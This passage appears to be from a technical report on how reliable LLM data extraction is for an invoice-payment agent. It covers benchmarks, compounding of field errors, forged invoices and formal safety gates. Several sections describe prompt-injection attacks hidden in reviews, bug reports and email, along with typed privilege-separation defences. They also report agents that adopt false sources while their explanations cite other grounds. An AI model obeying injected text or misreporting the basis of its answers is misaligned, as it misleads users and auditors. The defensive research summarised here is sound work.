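Ferguson and colleagues distinguish omission, where the model misses a value in the document, from hallucination, where it supplies a value that isn't there. The payment agent can make at least four other kinds of error.

| Error | On the invoice | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A bank account number in the footer | No bank account |
| Invented value | No due date | Due 2026-12-13 |
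| Right value in the wrong field | Issued 3 December, due 2 January | Due 2026-12-03 |
| Wrong entity | Marlow Electrical, a separate company | Supplier: Marlow |
| Wrong unit or currency | 4,800 US dollars | 4,800 in the company's own currency |
| Missed qualifier | "Estimated total 2,400, final bill to follow" | Amount: 2,400 |

Of these errors, a type check can catch only a missing value, and only if the field is required. But requiring a field encourages the model to invent a value. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, considers a silent error more dangerous than a visible gap. A missing bank account number stops the payment until somebody finds it, whereas an invented due date goes unnoticed.

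Models often put values in the wrong field because business documents contain many items of the same form. Zhang and colleagues mention utility bills that list both an electricity meter and a gas meter, and invoices with separate vendor, customer and account numbers.

Qualifiers are difficult because the schema may have no place for them. If someone has stamped a bill "superseded by invoice 212", a model can fill all five fields correctly and the agent will still pay a bill it should ignore. Zhang and colleagues' test includes 13 regulatory filings on which an official had later written a different value. Their schema has separate fields for the original and later values, so a system does not have to choose between them. The payment agent's schema could also include a field for the invoice's status.

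### Results on forms, reports and invoices

Typed forms are the easiest material that researchers have tested recently. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) used software to fill in 1,777 one-page US government forms with invented data, so they knew what every box contained. Almost every form had its own schema, with a median of 11 fields. Given page images, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, got 98.0% of fields right and made no mistakes on 82.8% of the forms.

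Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on a harder task, in which a model reads passages from Wikipedia and answers a question by filling in a structured record. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values and 48.6% of its complete records were correct. These accuracy scores probably understate how well the model would do in ordinary use, because the scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American", and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could.

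Zhang and colleagues ran the test closest to the payment agent's work. In June and July 2026, they tested 14 systems on a collection of 370 business documents, with 67 schemas and 4,869 pages. They scored the systems by F1, which combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of right values that the system returned. On the 20 supply-chain documents, which include invoices, receipts and utility bills, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.0%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 98.2% and GPT-5.5 95.9%. With only 20 documents, the ranking could easily be due to chance, but the scores suggest that 99% per field is realistic for a good system reading invoices.

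Scores varied more across the whole collection. GPT-5.5 scored 93.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 87.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 79.8%. GPT-5.5 and Claude ran as coding agents, which can reread the file and write programs to process it, whereas Gemini had to produce the record in a single call. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, a product of the company that Zhang and colleagues work for, scored highest, at 95.6%.

The systems differed most on long documents, although only 20 of the 370 had more than 50 pages. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages to 27.9% on those of more than 50, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 90.1% to 88.1%. Systems that did badly on long documents mostly dropped whole entries instead of misreading them. An agent that dropped many entries from a supplier's 60-page statement would leave those bills unpaid, which is a nuisance but does not break the payment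 rule.

Accuracy also depends on the number of fields. Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from late 2025 on 35 PDFs, with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. On credit agreements, which averaged 137 pages but needed only 13 fields, GPT-5 got 86.9% of fields right. On financial reports with 369 fields, none of the models produced a valid record. A record with five fields avoids this problem.

People also make mistakes when extracting data. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, hospital staff who copied lung-test results from patient files made six errors in 1,100 values (0.5%), five of them typing errors. The best model's score on supply-chain documents implies an error rate of about 1%, so models may be approaching human accuracy on clean invoices, although the two studies used very different material.

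### Live web pages

*LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction from 15 live websites, whose layouts can change without notice. The 342 requests included one for every player's profile link. Six human experts had an F1 score of 86.6%, while the best automated system, which ran on GPT-4o, scored 48.6%.

The gap is partly due to the task and the age of the models. Each system had to study one page and write a reusable rule for finding the same item on similar pages, because reading every page with a language model costs too much at scale. The payment agent looks up few pages and could read each one directly. If its developers used such rules, a rule could pick up the neighbouring item after a page was redesigned, and that item might well have the right type. Yang and colleagues found that rule-writing systems lost over 15% in F1 on average when they moved from old copies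 of websites to newer versions with a changed structure.

Agents can also collect facts from many websites into a table. *WideSearch* (2025) scores such tables by cell and by row, and counts a task as a success only if the entire table is right. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reports an F1 of 80.3% by cell and 56.5% by row for its system, the best of the six it compared. Some errors come from failing to find the right page, and a page the agent reads correctly may still be untrue.

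### How field errors add up

If each of n fields is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the whole record is right with probability pⁿ. For five fields at 99%,

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

so about 4.9% of records contain an error. Among 200 invoices, that is about ten.

Errors often cluster, however, because one faded scan or unusual layout can spoil several fields at once. If ε is the error rate per field, the share of wrong records must satisfy

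ε ≤ P(record wrong) ≤ nε

Suppose a model extracts five fields from each of 200 invoices and gets 1% of the fields wrong, or about ten of the 1,000. If the errors are concentrated in as few invoices as possible, two invoices (1%) are wrong in every field. If no invoice contains more than one error, ten invoices (5%) are wrong. Independent errors would affect about 4.9% of invoices, which is close to the worst case.

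The benchmarks show how much further accuracy falls when every value in a record has to be right.

| Material | System | Single values right | Whole records right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government forms | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 82.8% |
| Government forms | GPT-4o | 94.8% | 64.3% |
| Wikipedia passages | GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Tables from the web | SearchOS | 80.3% (F1) | 56.5% (F1, by row) |

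The forms average about 12 fields. If errors were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have got about 79% of forms entirely right and GPT-4o about 53%. Both did better, so their errors cluster somewhat, although variation in form length also explains part of the difference.

Human typists' errors can cluster far more strongly. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports on a medical project in which staff at one site entered about 1.5 million values for 1,492 people, roughly 1,000 per person. They got 1.5% of the values wrong. If those errors had been independent, practically every person's record would have contained at least one. Only 44% of the records did, and those averaged 35 errors each.

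When errors cluster in the same records, fewer payments are wrong, but the wrong ones are harder to catch by comparing the fields within a record. If the model reads a page that belongs to another invoice, all five fields will be wrong but will still agree with one another. If the model misreads a supplier's layout, it will make the same error on every bill that supplier sends. A clerk who notices the pattern can correct it permanently, but until then the supplier may receive wrong payments every week.

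If errors are independent, 99% accuracy per field is far too low for the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Their lower bound of about 82% for 200 safe payments assumed one error per thousand payments. To reach that rate with five independent fields per payment, the agent would have to read each field correctly about 99.98% of the time. At 99%, the chance that all 1,000 fields in the 200 records are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This overstates the danger because not every wrong field leads to an unsafe payment, but the difference is very large.

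Current benchmarks cannot confirm an error rate as low as one in 5,000. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 fields with no errors, and an answer key with an error rate at least that low. Barzelay and colleagues estimate that about 1.5% of their key may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues built part of theirs from values that several systems agreed on, so a mistake they all made would count as correct.

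### Scans, layouts and screenshots

Reading a scanned invoice involves image recognition. Even when a PDF contains the exact characters, their position matters. The number 1,900 may be recognisable as the total only because it is at the bottom of a column, next to a label, and no public standard specifies where suppliers must print their totals.

Barzelay and colleagues measured the effect of layout by giving models the same forms in four versions.

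| Version of the form | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text in reading order | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Text spaced to preserve the columns | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| Page image | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Spaced text and page image | 97.8% | 96.9% |

Plain text scored lowest, even though every character was exact. An agent that uses a file's original characters should therefore also keep their positions, and preferably look at the page too.

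Reading documents as images raises some of the same problems as camera perception, such as low resolution and rotation. When Barzelay and colleagues cut the resolution from 200 to 50 dots per inch, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.8% to 65.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 98.0% to 96.3%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% on rotated or image-only pages, compared with 93.6% overall. Those pages also came from a different mix of documents, so poor image quality may not explain the whole difference.

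Converting documents to text with character-recognition software first does not remove the difficulty. Singh and colleagues gave models text transcripts of 209 PDFs, including scanned pages and dense tables. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, extracted 67.2% of values correctly but only 11.3% of whole records. The researchers had checked the transcripts, so recognition errors were probably not the main cause of the mistakes. The documents were harder than the Wikipedia passages, and a length limit may have cut some answers short.

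Web pages also convey information through layout. The best system in Yang and colleagues' test first used a screenshot to find the right region of the page, and it did much better than methods that read only the page's code. But many of the system's failures that the researchers examined came from the steps that used the image.

Suppliers could avoid most of these problems by sending invoices in a standard electronic format such as Universal Business Language, which labels every field. Ordinary software could then fill in the record, and engineers could prove that it copied each field correctly. The critic's argument applies to invoices that suppliers write for people to read.

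### Quotations and sums

A model can quote the passage that each value came from, and ordinary software can check that the passage appears in the document. This check catches many invented values, but it misses an issue date entered in the due-date field, because the issue date does appear in the document. *EviBench* (2026) notes a similar weakness in its scoring, which can fail to flag a citation to a source that exists but is irrelevant.

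*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) measured how much a located source reveals. Claude Sonnet 5 read the text of shop receipts from CORD, a difficult collection, and only 49.0% of the values it gave were right. Values that the system could trace to a place in the text were right 35.2 percentage points more often than the others. If a company sent every untraced value to a person, and u is the share of untraced values, the accuracy of the rest would be

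0.490 + 0.352u

If half the values were sent to a person, about 67% of the rest would be right. Since u cannot exceed 1, the accuracy of the traced values must be below 84.2%. A quotation is therefore useful evidence, but far from sufficient on material this difficult.

A reviewer also needs to find the passage quickly. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the best system scored 84.9% for giving the right value with the right page, but only 46.4% for marking its exact position, a strict measure that required the marked box to overlap closely with a correct one. The general-purpose models and coding agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave no positions by default.

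Arithmetic can catch some misread numbers without anyone rereading the document. If an invoice has four line items and a total, software can add up the items and compare the result with the total. Suppose the model reads each of the five numbers correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. The check then fails on about 4.9% of invoices, or about ten in 200, although the model misreads the total on only about two. A clerk has to examine all ten, but a wrong total gets through only if another misreading cancels it out.

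The sum checks only one of the record's five fields. Check digits catch many errors in the account number, but no calculation reveals a wrong supplier or a missed "estimated". The software also has to account for the discounts and taxes on real invoices. The evidence that such checks help models is indirect. Coding agents, which can run them, generally did better than models that answered in one call, but they could also reread the document, so the benefit of the checks alone is unclear.

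### Repeated extraction and abstention

Hospitals and research projects have long dealt with typing errors by having two people enter the same data. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* explains that a third person then settles any differences. The six errors in 1,100 lung-test values occurred despite double entry. In the West African project, double entry revealed errors in 7.9% to 44.2% of people's records, depending on the site. The project reports an error rate of zero after correction, but that figure excludes any mistake both typists made.

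Two models can check each other in the same way. If each reads 99% of fields correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree on all five fields for about 90% of invoices, and a clerk will need to check 19 of the 200. As with translations of rules, the agreed values are reliable only if the models rarely make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that systems from the same family share errors, so running one model twice is a weak check.

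Kumar's system reads each document in two ways. In one reading, the model looks for each field in turn. In the other, it goes through the document and lists the values it finds without searching for particular fields. On a set of invoices with 55 possible fields, about 26% of the extracted values were wrong, but 99.1% of those in the highest-confidence group were right. The benefit depends on how many values fall in that group. Even within it, five values would all be right only 95.6% of the time if errors were independent.

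Declining to answer when confidence is low is called abstention. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) measures it with two quantities. If c(X) is the system's confidence in its reading of document X, and it accepts readings with a confidence of at least t, then

coverage = P(c(X) ≥ t)

selective risk = E[loss | c(X) ≥ t]

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides for itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, if every error counts as a loss of 1. Either number is hard to interpret without the other.

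Abstentions add up across fields just as errors do. If the agent accepts each field 90% of the time, independently of the others, it accepts all five on only 59% of invoices, and a clerk has to look at the other 82 of the 200. If the abstentions all fell on the same badly scanned invoices, the clerk would have only 20 to review. The company can also limit reviews to the fields that matter most, such as the bank account, and tolerate a few wrong due dates.

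*RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test on Indian medical prescriptions, measures a model's behaviour separately for clear, hard-to-read and missing entries. A careful model should fill in the clear entries, attempt fewer of the hard ones and leave the missing ones blank. The test separates them because a high rate of abstention can also come from an unresponsive model, which leaves most of the clear entries blank too.

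The company would have to choose the confidence threshold using past invoices, so abstention has the same problem as conformal prediction when new invoices differ from old ones. Abstention also does not protect against a forged invoice that is easy to read. If a fraudster copies Hartley's usual layout and changes only the account number, the model can read every field correctly and with high confidence.

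## Why a correctly typed value can still be false

A model that copies every field of the forged Hartley invoice correctly still produces a false record, because the bank account belongs to a fraudster. A value can also be false without fraud. Suppose the agent checks another bill against the supplier's website, which lists a pump at 1,900. If the page dates from last year and the pump now costs 2,400, the model records the wrong price even though it copies the figure correctly.

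Forged invoices are one form of business email compromise, in which criminals email victims while posing as a colleague or supplier. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, second only to investment fraud. CyberScoop reports that most of the money was sent by wire transfer.

### What a document says and what is true

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for what people learn from others' word. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the inference from "S said that p" to "p". For the forged invoice, p is the claim that Hartley's account has a certain number. A correct reading establishes that the invoice lists that number, but the invoice can't establish whether Hartley really uses that account.

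If r is the probability that the model misreads a field and u the probability that the document itself is false there, then

P(record wrong) ≤ r + u

Suppose the model misreads 1% of account numbers and 0.2% of invoices contain a false number. Then at most 1.2% of the records are wrong. Even if the model read every number correctly, 0.2% of the records would still be wrong because the numbers on those invoices are false.

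A recogniser that interprets a camera image correctly is usually right about the street as well, because light from a pedestrian forms the image whatever anyone intends. There are exceptions, such as a life-size poster of a pedestrian, but somebody has to put the poster in the street, whereas anyone with an email account can write a false sentence.

### Typed values as a defence against hidden commands

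Some false text is dangerous because it contains a command. Developers can keep commands away from the model that acts, even if they cannot stop another model from being fooled. In an earlier design, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison in 2023, a quarantined agent reads untrusted text and a privileged agent chooses actions without seeing that text. This works for summarising emails, but it fails when the right action depends on their content.

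*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the rule by letting the quarantined agent pass on integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part), booleans (true or false) and items from a fixed list. Decoding software enforces these types, as it does for an invoice schema.

A number, a true-or-false value or an item from a fixed list cannot carry a new command, because a command needs words that the attacker chooses. The first two contain no such words, and a developer has vetted every item on the list in advance. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of arrays, since a long series of numbers could spell out a message. A single very large integer could also encode one, because computers store text as numbers. A cautious developer would therefore limit the range of integers too.

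Jacob and colleagues tested the design on three tasks. The shopping agent handled 500 requests in a simulated online store. The quarantined agent gave each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. Attack text hidden in a review was meant to steer the agent away from the product. The calendar agent arranged meetings by email between 100 pairs of simulated people, and the attacker tried to obtain private calendar entries. The bug-fixing agent worked from 180 real bug reports, to which the researchers had added a request to create an unrelated file.

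| Task | What the quarantined agent may pass on | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Successful attacks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | Two scores per review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | Time slots from a fixed list | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | Type of bug, size of fix, file and line numbers | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

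The zeros alone would be weak evidence, because each experiment used one fixed attack text and a cleverer attacker might have done better. The security claim therefore depends on the argument about types.

That claim covers only commands. Jacob and colleagues' threat model excludes inputs that mislead through false content, and they acknowledge that an attacker could still steer the values the quarantined agent passes on. This is a serious gap for the payment agent. An invoice footer stating that Dana has approved the payment may lead the quarantined agent to set "approved" to true, even if the footer contains no command. The company can prevent this particular error by leaving "approved" out of the invoice schema, so that only messages from Dana can set it. But the account number has to stay in the schema, and a fraudster can put any number on the invoice.

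### What a narrow type discards

A narrower type gives the writer of a text less influence over the agent. The two review scores allow 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, whereas an 18-digit account number allows 10¹⁸ values. A fixed list of 40 known supplier accounts allows only 40, but it excludes Hartley's new account when Hartley really does change banks.

The same trade-off affects Dana's replies. If she writes "fine, once they've corrected the tax", a true-or-false field forces the model to drop either the approval or the condition. A list that includes "approved on a condition" records that there is a condition, but not what it is. Only free text keeps the condition, but free text can also contain a command.

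In the bug-fixing task, this reduced success by 23.3 percentage points, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports. They also needed considerable testing to find a workable set of fields. Success did not fall in the other two tasks, because a few scores or time slots held nearly everything the agent needed.

However, the number of possible messages does not measure the possible harm. A true-or-false field allows only two messages, and one of them can release a payment of 20,000.

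### When an attacker chooses the page

An error rate measured on ordinary pages is an average. If D(x) is the share of ordinary pages that are exactly x, and e(x) is the probability that the model misreads x, the measured rate estimates

ε = Σₓ D(x) e(x)

An attacker does not draw pages from D. The attacker picks one page, and all that the average implies about it is

e(x) ≤ ε / D(x)

A newly forged invoice has almost no chance of appearing in ordinary traffic, so D(x) is close to zero, the right-hand side is far above 1, and the measured error rate gives no useful bound. A model that misreads 1% of ordinary pages may misread the attacker's page every time.

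Attackers can also search for such a page. If they can test drafts on a similar model, and each draft has an independent 1% chance of causing the error they want, 200 drafts give them about an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. Jacob and colleagues note that prompt-injection detectors, and models trained to resist prompt injection, often do well on fixed tests but fail against attackers who adapt to them.

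*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports such a difference for a model that judges whether two statements contradict each other. The model was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary test and 70.2% on a test that people had written to fool such models. An attacker who studied this model could probably lower its accuracy further.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness in averages by changing a photograph's pixels so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier gives the wrong label. Similarly, a model can misread wording that people understand. Researchers prove robustness to rule out such errors within a set of permitted changes. But an attacker who writes a plain false sentence doesn't need the model to misread it. If the sentence gives a fraudster's account number, even a perfectly robust model will copy that number accurately.

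Both fields also use voting as a defence. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label is chosen, which gives a guarantee against alterations up to a certain size. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes a version for text, in which a model answers from each retrieved passage separately and software combines the answers securely. Its guarantee depends on how many passages the attacker controls, not on how much they were altered.

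### Agents that meet false sources

Recent tests show that agents often accept a false statement even when evidence against it is available to them. *DRNOISE* (2026) contains 100 research tasks, each with two chains of records that lead to the same answer. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record names the supplier, so the agent has to combine the certificate and delivery records. *DRNOISE* then adds one trade review that plainly names a different supplier.

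That single false document lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record in every task but stopped searching sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. In a separate set of runs, a general instruction to verify evidence raised its accuracy only from 12% to 28%. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to between 64% and 67%, but whoever wrote them already knew what form the false document would take.

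Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found the same pattern with older models and an invented internet of 15,476 articles. When they placed one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. It made hardly any extra tool calls (6.61 on average instead of 6.45), and the models generally stayed confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Few people took part, but their results show that the true sources were enough to answer the questions.

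Old information misleads agents too. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote search results to contain a plausible wrong value, such as a former German chancellor's name in place of the current one's. Fourteen models adopted the wrong value in 68.0% of cases on average. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so in roughly half of cases.

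These rates partly reflect the purpose of a search tool, which is to supply facts the model doesn't know. A fairer measure counts only questions that a model had answered correctly without searching, and the four newer models still switched to the wrong value on 33.3% to 40.0% of these. Models adopted wrong values most often for facts that change quickly, which is a concern for anyone using an agent to check prices.

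Language models often fail to give reliable sources more weight than unreliable ones. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave another figure, and measured how far their answers moved towards it. The models moved further for reliable sites than for unreliable ones at a rate close to chance, and a site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability. Newer and larger models did no better, though the newest one tested was GPT-5. Asking a model to rate the source before answering helped somewhat.

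Explicit labels have also had small effects. When Yang and colleagues labeled false search results as low-reliability and told six models to consider the label, average adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 followed the false claim in 84.0% of the tasks it could otherwise solve when the claim came from a trade review, and in 54.3% when it came from an anonymous forum post. Presenting the claim as an official audit report instead of a trade review made almost no difference (82.7%).

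Agents also seldom report problems. Yang and colleagues found warnings in only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false value from a search or a calculation tool, although some models had questioned the value in their reasoning. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, gave agents a false claim about a medical image. When agents followed the claim, their written explanations almost never mentioned a conflict, and at least two thirds of the explanations in every experimental group cited the image as the basis for the answer. An auditor would have concluded that the error came from the image. Because a model's own account may be wrong, ordinary software should record where each value came from.

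### Grounds for believing a value

Provenance identifies which source the company is relying on, though it does not make the value true. "The account ends in 4417" becomes "the footer of an email attachment received on 3 December gives an account ending in 4417". The company can then ask whether that source has the authority to settle the matter. Hartley is the authority on its own bank account, Dana on her approvals, and the warehouse on whether the goods arrived.

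Software can check four kinds of support for a value, each of which adds an assumption.

| Support | What software checks | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The holder of a certain cryptographic key issued it, and nobody has altered it since | The key belongs to the right signer, nobody has stolen it, and the signer is honest and well informed |
| Authoritative database | The value matches the stored entry | The entry is right and current, and the response is complete |
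| Independent sources | Enough of them give the same value | They have no common origin, and an attacker controls few of them |
| Freshness rule | The stated date is recent enough | The date is honest, and the fact rarely changes within the time limit |

Requiring a signature on all of Hartley's bills would expose the forged invoice if the company already held Hartley's key. It would not expose the old price, because last year's price list is still correctly signed. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a web standard for signed claims, warns that being able to verify a credential does not imply that its claims are true. Dana's approval is an exception if company policy defines approval as her signature on a payment request, because signing the request then creates the approval.

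With a database, software can, without a language model, compare the account on the invoice with the one in the supplier ledger and stop the payment if they differ. When a model has to interpret the records, the results in *DRNOISE* are somewhat encouraging. GPT-5.4 solved 91 of the 100 tasks when it received all the underlying records along with the false document, compared with 12 when it had to search for the records.

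An accurate database response can still mislead by omitting something. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compares 40 tool responses that omit an important disclosure with versions that include it. In one example, a search returns 20 documents from 1920, an agent reports that these are the only ones, and a second model wrongly marks the claim as supported. In most cases, the checking models reversed their judgement when given the fuller version. In the accounts department, a query that returned only the first 20 approvals could miss a later message in which Dana withdrew one. The ledger's entries also originally relied on what somebody said, so a fraudster who can't get past the comparison may ask the company to update the ledger instead.

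Agreement between sources is the most natural test for a price on the web. Shen and colleagues automate it in four steps:

1. A model answers the question from each retrieved document separately.
2. A second model marks every pair of answers that contradict each other.
3. Software selects the largest group of documents without a contradiction, preferring higher-ranked search results in a tie.
4. The model gives a final answer using only that group.

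If the second model never errs and the attacker controls fewer than half the documents, the selected group contains all the uncorrupted documents and no others. Shen and colleagues also prove that if the second model does make mistakes, the probability of selecting a corrupted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided the attacker controls at most a fifth of them and the error rates are low enough. One of those error rates is for comparisons with text the attacker wrote, and tests on ordinary pages cannot bound it.

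A value that nobody has tampered with can also be false. Ten shops that copied last year's price from the same catalogue will agree with one another, even if it is now wrong. Documents count as separate evidence only if they come from separate sources. An invoice, a covering email and a linked fake website will all agree if the same fraudster produced them.

For prices, the company could add a freshness rule. If a price changes at random λ times a year on average, the probability that a figure t years old is still current is

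e^(−λt)

If a price changes once a year on average, a page updated 30 days ago has about a 92% chance of being current, while a page updated a year ago has about a 37% chance. These estimates apply only if the date refers to the price, because many websites display today's date on pages that nobody has revised for years.

Always preferring the latest information is unsafe for bank accounts, because the newest account number on file is the one most likely to come from a fraudster. The company could instead hold any payment to a recently changed account until an employee has called the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the change.

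## What the proof guarantees once text has been read

A company that telephones suppliers before paying into new accounts will still sometimes act on a wrong record. A safety proof remains useful there, provided that everyone knows what it depends on. For the payment agent, it supplies a conditional guarantee:

(rule matches intent) ∧ (record is correct) ∧ (world model is sound) ⇒ payment is safe

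The rule matches the intent if the formula about payments above 5,000 expresses what the user meant. The record is correct if its fields agree with the facts, including whether Dana approved. The world model is sound if it allows for everything the agent and the bank's software can really do, which requires, for example, that no payment can bypass the gate. The proof establishes the implication, but people need other grounds for believing the three conditions to the left of the arrow.

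### Adding up the ways to fail

If a payment does harm, either one of the conditions was false or the proof itself left some risk, as it does when a verifier proves only a bound on the probability of a violation. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ m + r + u + w + δ

where m is the probability that the rule doesn't match the intent, r that the model misreads the documents, u that a document is itself false, w that the world model is wrong, and δ the risk left by the proof.

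Suppose the finance director has signed the formula as company policy, which brings m close to zero, and the other terms have these illustrative values:

| Source of error | Probability per payment | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading (r) | 1% | 62.5% |
| False documents (u) | 0.5% | 31.2% |
| World model (w) | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| Proof (δ) | 0.0001% | 0.006% |
| Total | 1.6001% | |

A perfect proof would lower the total only to 1.6%, whereas halving the misreadings would lower it to 1.1%. If the model never misread anything, 0.6% would remain, mostly from false documents. The table's 1% misreading rate is for the whole record. If it were 1% for each of five fields, the total could reach 5.6%.

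These totals are upper limits. Many wrong records do no harm, such as one with a due date that is off by a day.

*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) proves a similar bound for agents that work from images and text. Its gate allows an action only if every fact on the gate's checklist has an accepted certificate. The bound limits the probability that an unsupported statement by the model turns a "block" or "ask" into an "allow" to the sum of three parts: the chance that the checklist omits an important fact, the chance that something bypasses the gate, and, for each unsupported fact, the chance that the gate accepts a certificate for it. The paper calls this "a safety decomposition rather than a perception guarantee". The bound covers only errors that wrongly allow an action, so it would count an approval that Dana never gave but not an overlooked approval.

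The sum holds however the errors are related, but its terms are hard to measure. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives several reasons. Standard statistical bounds assume independent trials, but each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones. If the same language model does several jobs, one weakness can make them all fail together. When a developer replaces the model, the company has to measure the probabilities again. In the paper's worked example, an error of four percentage points in one estimate changes the final bound by the same amount. An attacker who chooses what the agent reads can also make r far higher than any measured average.

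### From one payment to two hundred

Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ comes to about 82% for 200 payments if the world model is wrong with a probability ε of 0.1% at each one. For an agent that reads text, however, a wrong record also puts the model in the wrong state, so ε has to include misreadings and false documents:

(1 − 0.016)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

The guaranteed probability that all 200 payments are safe falls to about 4%.

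Dalrymple and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step. This is valid if the chance of an error never exceeds ε, whatever happened in the steps before. A company that knows only the average for each payment has to use the sum instead:

P(harm in n payments) ≤ m + n(r + u + w + δ)

The term m appears once because a wrong rule is wrong for every payment. For ten payments, the product guarantees safety with probability 85% and the sum with 84%, so the choice hardly matters. For 200 payments, the sum exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability, but it still shows that the expected number of payments with a failed assumption is at most 3.2.

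Critical control systems have to meet much stricter limits. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a typical requirement of less than one failure in a billion demands, which testing alone cannot establish. They recommend trusting AI components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler guards that engineers can fully understand. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They also concede that a guard often needs AI to perceive its surroundings. The same is true of a payment gate that has to determine whether Dana said yes.

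Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum from designs that assume nothing about how well the AI works to designs that rely on evidence that it works well. Two systems from late 2026 lie towards opposite ends.

### A gate that ignores the conversation

LEANGUARD, the gate that checks tool calls against a policy written in Lean, makes no assumptions about the agent's reasoning. Its policies contain permits, which authorise a class of actions, requirements, which add conditions, and prohibitions. The gate decides as follows:

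allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no check has an error)

The last condition covers missing data. Suppose the rule is "pay unless Dana has refused" and the field recording her refusal is missing. A program that read the missing field as no refusal would pay. LEANGUARD treats the missing field as an error and blocks the call.

Its rules can also refer to the past, requiring that something was true at the previous event, happened at least once, or has remained true since some event. A rule of the last kind could handle a change of bank details by requiring that the supplier's account has stayed the same since Dana approved the invoice.

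Sankar and colleagues proved their theorem about the gate for every possible history. A computer checks the proof once, when it builds the policy, so the gate does not have to prove anything while the agent works. The customer-service policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted the policies and people corrected them.

The team ran 278 customer-service tasks with each of five models. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate, 68.9% when the gate only refused forbidden calls, and 70.9% when it also reported the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could be due to chance. Completion fell more in retail, by 7.9 percentage points even with the hints.

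The theorem assumes the facts in the record are true and covers only tool calls, so it does not limit what the agent writes. In the attack tests, 289 attacks succeeded with the gate in place, although the gate allowed no calls that changed anything in those runs. The harm was in the agent's replies, such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement about company policy. The payment agent could similarly tell its user that Dana had approved a bill, and the user might then pay it by hand.

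### A program that asks small models

In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) describe a system that reads text inside the program. It turns a written policy into Python code that uses extractors and learned predicates. An extractor is a fixed function that selects or counts pieces of text. A learned predicate is a narrow question that a small language model answers with a label, such as "true" or "false". For Dana's email, an extractor could select her latest message and a predicate could ask whether it approves the payment without conditions. The code would then combine the answer with the payment amount.

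Claude Opus 4.8 writes the program and revises it for up to eight rounds. After each revision, the same model, in another role, invents inputs on which the program and the policy may differ, each with an intended label. Then, as a "teacher", it labels each input by reading the full policy, without seeing the intended label. An input is added to the training examples only if the two labels match. Both labels may still be wrong, since the same model produces them.

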